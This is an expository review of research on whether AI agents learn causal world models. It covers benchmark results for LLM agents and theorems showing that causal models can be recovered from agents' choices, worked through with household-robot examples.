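Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are very good at working out unknown rules when they have the right tools. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built software that has a language model write its theory of an environment as a program. The program is a readable world model that takes a situation and an action and predicts what the language model will see next. Schema runs the program on everything that has happened so far and reports any wrong predictions. The language model can then use the program to search for a plan. As it carries out the plan, Schema compares each prediction with the result and stops at the first mismatch.

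Zeng and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it takes, with first-time human players at 100 per cent. Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent with an ordinary coding tool and 99.2 per cent with Schema. With Schema, it completed all 25 public games and used 57 per cent as many actions as the human players. On DiG-bench, a set of 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 games without Schema and 19 with it. At maximum effort, it won 19 without Schema and all 21 with it.

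Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by removing them one at a time and running an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games. The full version scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 62.3 per cent without the check against past results, 59.2 without planning, 58.8 when the model wrote its theory in prose, and 52.4 when it didn't stop at wrong predictions.

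One of these failures shows why checking a theory against past results isn't enough. In a game with refuelling stations that work only once, the model's theory was that they could be reused. That theory fits every result until the player returns to a used station. Without the check during play, the model took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

Playing these games differs from recovering a hidden causal graph because the rules are exact and the player doesn't have to separate an action's effect from a confounder's influence. The games are also public, so the model's training data could have included descriptions of them. That wouldn't explain the difference Schema makes, because both scores come from the same model, but testing on random systems would be a better safeguard against prior exposure.

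### When a causal model helps an agent

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) examines agents that use several connected services, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. The method searches records of past actions for cases where a change in one service leads to a change in another, and builds a graph of these links. Before the agent acts, the method uses the graph to check whether the action's preconditions hold and to predict how the action will affect other services.

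In a simulation, strengthening a hidden confounder of the action and its outcome raised the squared error of a predictor trained on observations from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a predictor with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. This agrees with the theory, but on real tasks, having the right structure wasn't enough. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| What the agent has | Online shop | Household tasks |
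|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Model of usual sequences | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| True causal structure | 52.4 | 42.5 |
| Song and Cai's method | 54.9 | 49.6 |

On the household tasks, an agent with the true causal structure barely did better than one with no world model. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, success with the true structure rose from 45 to 75 per cent when the researchers highlighted the current goal without changing the causal information. Failure at a task therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks the relevant causal knowledge. Song and Cai conclude that causal information helps when an agent can find it in the evidence and use it at the moment of decision. They regard most of these comparisons as diagnostic rather than as precise rankings.

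Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a more pessimistic explanation of the failures. They prove that some kinds of training can't reliably separate two causal graphs whose written descriptions are almost identical. Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning, learning from preferences and learning from examples in the prompt, but not reinforcement learning, and it assumes that training barely changes the network's internal features. Their alternative is to ask the language model a series of yes-or-no questions about interventions and let a separate program combine the answers. But the model only predicts the interventions' effects, and nobody carries the interventions out, so the answers add no new evidence about the system. The correct answer to every question in the new test set is no, so a model could pass by always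 answering no.

None of these studies rewarded a language model for discovering a causal model. A direct test would train a language model on random systems in which it is allowed to set only some variables, and reward it for predicting the effect of setting one of the others. The permitted experiments would have to provide enough information to determine that effect. The test should use systems from a different generator and compare the trained model, on the same questions, with the same model before this training and with a classical algorithm that receives the same data.

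## Deciding whether success shows that the agent holds a causal model

An agent may pass a well-designed test on interventions absent from its training by working out its answers from a causal model. It may also pass by following a simpler rule that agrees with the causal model on the interventions tested. Each intervention added to the test rules out some of these simpler rules, and several theorems describe what follows if the agent does well on every intervention.

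The oldest result of this kind is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the "model" in this theorem can be trivial, so it proves much less than the common reading, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They prove a stronger theorem. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of its surroundings from those decisions alone, whatever the agent's training or architecture.

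### Reading a probability from a bet

The core of the proof is a method for inferring a number from an agent's choices. The household robot bets on whether the boiler, which it cannot see, is running. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The boiler runs 70 per cent of the time, so the robot should bet "on".

Now somebody shuts the boiler off with probability q. The robot knows q, but doesn't know whether the boiler has been shut off this time. The boiler is running with probability 0.7 × (1 − q), and a perfect robot changes its bet to "off" when this falls to one half:

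0.7 × (1 − q) = 1/2, so q = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

An observer who has no idea how often the boiler runs can increase q, note where the bet changes, and calculate

p = 1 / (2 × (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

The robot has revealed the probability although it only ever answered "on" or "off".

Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05. The robot may then choose either bet when q is close to 2/7, because the two are almost equally good there. Their expected payoffs differ by 1.4 × (1 − q) − 1, which is within 0.05 of zero when q is between 0.25 and about 0.32. Outside that range the robot has to choose the better bet. It can therefore switch bets at any point within the range, and the observer's estimate can be anywhere from 0.7/1.05 ≈ 0.67 to 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.74.

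Testing intermediate values of q is essential because the robot would bet "on" at q = 0 and "off" at q = 1 whether the boiler ran 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

### Finding which way the cause runs

The wall also has a dial, which is up 60 per cent of the time. The boiler runs 90 per cent of the time when the dial is up and 40 per cent when it is down, so the overall proportion of time it runs is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The dial could be a control that starts the boiler or a gauge that responds to it. A robot that only watched would have the same records in either case.

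The observer can distinguish the two by having somebody set the dial and repeating the bets. The robot knows how the dial has been set.

| What somebody does to the dial | If the dial is a control | If the dial is a gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Boiler runs 70% of the time, bet changes at q = 2/7 | Boiler runs 70% of the time, bet changes at q = 2/7 |
| Turns it up | Boiler runs 90% of the time, bet changes at q = 4/9 | Boiler runs 70% of the time, bet changes at q = 2/7 |
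| Turns it down | Boiler runs 40% of the time, robot bets "off" from the start | Boiler runs 70% of the time, bet changes at q = 2/7 |

If the change stays at 2/7 throughout, the dial doesn't affect the boiler. To measure how the boiler affects the dial, the observer needs a payoff that also depends on the dial, such as a bet on its position. If the dial is a gauge, it is up 77 per cent of the time when somebody forces the boiler on and 20 per cent when somebody forces it off. If the dial is a control, it is up 60 per cent of the time in both cases.

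With more variables, the observer fixes all of them except one, so the remaining one depends only on its direct causes. Changing the fixed variables one at a time shows which are direct causes and how strong their effects are. The procedure starts from the variables that enter the reward directly and works backwards. Regret makes the results less precise here too. If setting the dial only raised the boiler's chance of running from 0.70 to 0.72, a robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could behave the same way whether or not the effect existed.

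### The three theorems and their assumptions

Richens and Everitt state their results for local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value. Examples include fixing the dial at "up", adding five degrees to a temperature, and hiding one of the agent's inputs. Making the boiler follow the dial is not a local intervention, because the rule uses the dial's value to set the boiler. If the dial already follows the boiler, this change would create a loop, so it can't be defined without knowing the graph. A mixture applies different local interventions with chosen probabilities, such as shutting off the boiler with probability q.

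The first theorem covers an agent that has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the reward, including relations between variables the agent never observes. The second theorem allows a regret of up to δ. An observer can then recover an approximate model from the policies, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak links but contains no false ones. The third theorem is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can calculate an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any reward based on the same variables, and an approximate model leads to a policy with low regret.

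One of several assumptions behind these results is that the agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the reward. A bet about a boiler meets this assumption because it does not affect the boiler. Most reinforcement learning problems do not meet it, since the agent's actions change its environment, as when a robot pushes a block. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

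The agent also knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a new ward and knows that the patients there have had a certain treatment, but can't experiment on them first. They argue that giving the agent this information strengthens the result because it makes the task easier. An agent that can do the task without the information could also do it with the information, by ignoring it, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also required for the harder one.

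A third assumption is that no single policy is best in every environment. If betting "on" always paid more than betting "off", regardless of the boiler's state, the robot could bet perfectly without knowing anything about boilers.

In the technical sense, "almost all environments" means that if someone drew the probabilities and rewards at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. Exceptions still exist. Some variables change only how widely an outcome varies and never its average, so they can't be inferred from the choices of an agent that maximises average reward. A result for almost all environments may also not hold in a particular one. Games with exact rules, where every probability is 0 or 1, are a special case that a random draw would never produce.

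The observer has to know the reward function and the full list of variables, including every common cause. The agent also has to do well under interventions on all of these variables, even those it can't see.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other, and a choice between two actions. Instead of training agents, they calculated the best action under each intervention and, whenever the other action also met the regret bound, picked one of the two at random. When the bound was 30 per cent of the original difference in expected reward between the actions, the method still correctly identified which variable affected the other in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

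Random errors have little effect on this method, however. If the household robot tosses a coin whenever q is between 0.25 and 0.32, its mistakes on either side of 2/7 cancel, and the observer still calculates 0.7. A robot that always kept betting "on" for too long would give an estimate of 0.74 every time. A trained agent could well be biased in this way, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for trained agents with the same regret.

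The theorems also imply that training data can't guarantee low regret under every intervention if they don't identify the causal model. Suppose somebody turns down the dial for the robot that has only watched the boiler and the dial. The robot loses 0.2 in expected payoff if it bets "on" and the dial is a control, and 0.4 if it bets "off" and the dial is a gauge. Richens and Everitt similarly argue that image classifiers and other systems that have to work on data from a new source face a hidden problem of causal discovery, which may be impossible to solve from the training data.

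### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue many different goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and turning on the dishwasher at the next step. It can also be a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent in the theorem has a failure rate of at most δ for every goal up to depth n, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

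Suppose the household robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an observer wants to recover that probability from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can begin by raising its left arm, and then the door has to open at most k times in ten pushes, or it can begin by raising its right arm, and then the door has to open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and the arm it raises shows the observer which one it chose.

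The observer increases k from 0. The chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so a perfect robot changes arms at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts one half from this k and divides by the number of pushes, giving an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot changes arms at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error for a transition with true probability p is at most

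√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and 100 pushes make one of depth 201. For the sticky door and a perfect robot, the error bound is 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. If the robot achieved only half the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 201 would rise to 0.06. So we can recover an accurate model even from an agent that fails often, as long as it can handle deep enough goals. The bound is less helpful for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is ten times a true probability of 0.001.

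Goals that end after one step reveal far less. To decide whether to push the door or pull it, the robot needs to know only which is more likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether the chances of success were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal even if we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from it.

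They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents, but the algorithm still worked on them.

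However, the researchers designed these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model without looking inside the agent. The experiment doesn't address whether a model-free agent would develop one.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot facing the sticky door could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

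For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between seeing the door open and seeing it stay shut, each for a given number of pushes in a row. Three openings in a row have a probability of 0.34, one failure has a probability of 0.30, and four openings in a row have a probability of 0.24. If the robot prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings, the observer knows that the door opens on between 68 and 72 per cent of pushes.

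The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, and even for an agent to which every state looks the same, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. In the proof, the agent needs to know the odds only when it makes its first choice. After that, it can do no better than wander at random until it has tried the action often enough, and it may reach its goal without noticing. The result depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

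### What an agent has to remember

In all of these theorems, the agent is told its goal or which intervention has taken place. Yamin and colleagues study agents that know the goal but have to infer from experience how the environment has changed. They prove that if two versions of an environment require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each version.

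They measure the difference on a scale from 0, where the two distributions of memories are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. It must be at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one η for each version:

η = regret / (chance of reaching the situation × discount × cost of a wrong action).

Suppose an agent has a regret of 0.05, always reaches the situation, and loses 0.5 by choosing wrongly there. If we ignore the discount, each η is 0.1, so the difference must be at least 0.8.

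An agent's memory can differ between the two versions of the environment without containing a model of either, since a single bit could separate them. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can decode the effects of actions from the memory, but they also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how valuable each action is for a range of simple goals that test what happens next. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because those values are predictions about the next state.

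The experiment used agents trained in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The agent is told which arm to reach the end of, but not when the up and down controls are swapped, which happens in some episodes. After training, the researchers fitted a small network to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and action.

| Agent | Success | Wrong predictions at the fork | Wrong if always guessing the commonest result |
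|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19 | 28 | 28 |
| Sees the last three steps | 88 | 33 | 47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75 | 17 | 46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78 | 28 | 48 |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100 | 0 | 50 |

When the agents first reached the fork, they hadn't yet tried to go up or down, so nothing in their internal states showed whether the controls were swapped. When the agents with memory came back to the fork, a simple classifier using their internal states correctly identified whether the controls were swapped in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. For the agent without memory, the classifier's accuracy remained at chance.

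Among the agents that had to work out the controls for themselves, the one that saw the last three steps reached the right end most often, but the decoder made far fewer mistakes when predicting from the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only positions. So a higher success rate doesn't reliably mean that more of a model can be recovered. The agents had also practised with both versions of the controls, so the test didn't involve a novel intervention.

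### Whether trained agents meet the conditions

The theorems assume an agent that already does well across an enormous range of interventions or goals. They don't show that reinforcement learning produces such agents, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. Training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but a simple reward signal may not be enough for the agent to do so, and it can't do so if the training data don't identify the model.

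The tested systems fall well short of these conditions. The world models in AnyGoal often failed to support new goals made of familiar parts, and Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz used a single value of each variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a smaller set of interventions to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't say which part.

In a small system, a tester can work this out by finding which models would lead to the same choices. Suppose a robot bets "on" at q = 0.25 and "off" at q = 0.32. If both bets are optimal, the boiler runs between 67 and 74 per cent of the time. Without these two tests, any number of tests with q below 0.2 would only have shown that the figure is above one half or a little higher. Interventions close to the point where rival models disagree are much more informative than extra interventions where all of them lead to the same action.

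The calculation gives the right answer only if the robot's bets are good. If the robot acted as though the boiler ran 60 per cent of the time, it would change its bet at q = 1/6, and the observer would calculate 0.6. Richens and colleagues note that their algorithm can therefore also recover an agent's world model, accurate or not, if the agent acts consistently with it. Testers must compare the recovered model with the real environment to find out whether it is accurate.

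### A table of bets

Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent uses one. A robot's entire program could be a table of 101 rows, one for each value of q from 0.00 to 1.00, with "on" in every row up to 0.28 and "off" in the rest. An observer could calculate from the robot's answers that the boiler runs about 70 per cent of the time, but the robot never uses that number, which appears nowhere in its program.

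The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a correct "on" now pays 2, while a correct "off" still pays 1. The best point to change the bet moves to q = 11/21 ≈ 0.52. A robot that works from the probability can calculate this, but the robot with the table will keep changing its bet at 0.29. By the third theorem, an observer who had recovered the causal model could calculate the new policy, even though the robot with the table could not.

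Richens and colleagues accept the distinction. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with it or make claims about what the agent knows. Richens and Everitt similarly describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Their broader statements, such as that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, are true in this sense but are easily read as claiming more.

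There is good reason to doubt that a capable agent could be just a lookup table. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real network could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handled all of them would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it relies on the network's limited size and doesn't come from the theorems. The proof for goal-directed agents needs only a small set of specially constructed goals.

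A tester can look for a reusable model by recovering it from some of the agent's choices and using it to predict the others. For the boiler, the tester would estimate the probability from bets that pay 1, then predict where the robot will change its bet when "on" pays 2. The tester should predict choices under new interventions as well as new rewards, and compare these predictions with those of a curve fitted to the earlier choices.

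Another approach is to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when the new position was outside the training distribution. This is much better evidence that a network uses a model than correct predictions alone would be.

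Richens and colleagues note that a model found by decoding a network's activity may be partly in the decoding tool. But they also point out that looking inside the network can reveal knowledge that the agent's behaviour doesn't show, since an agent with a good world model might plan badly and fail at many goals.

### Interventions the agent has no action for

Suppose the robot's only control is a button that usually turns the boiler on and the dial up within a single time step. After enough practice, the robot can predict how often each combination of boiler and dial states will follow a press. It can use those predictions to pursue any goal that involves the boiler, the dial and the button.

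Now a repairman holds the dial down, and the robot has to predict whether pressing the button will still start the boiler. It will if the button starts the boiler and the boiler moves the dial, but not if the button moves the dial and the dial starts the boiler. Both causal graphs can produce the same transition probabilities for the button, so the robot could be perfect at every goal and still have no basis for an answer.

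Richens and colleagues use the same kind of case to compare the two main theorems. An agent can reach new goals in a familiar environment if it knows the transition probabilities for its own actions. It may also need to know how variables affect one another within a time step to cope with interventions on the environment, and the transition probabilities generally don't determine this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. The transition probabilities contain some causal information, but the researchers leave the question of how much to later work.

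A claim that an agent has a world model should therefore specify whose interventions the model covers. The robot's success with the button is evidence that it can predict the results of pressing the button in new sequences and for new purposes. To show that it can also predict the results of the repairman's interventions, a tester would have to hold the dial in place, or check that the robot's data include another action that separates the dial from the boiler.
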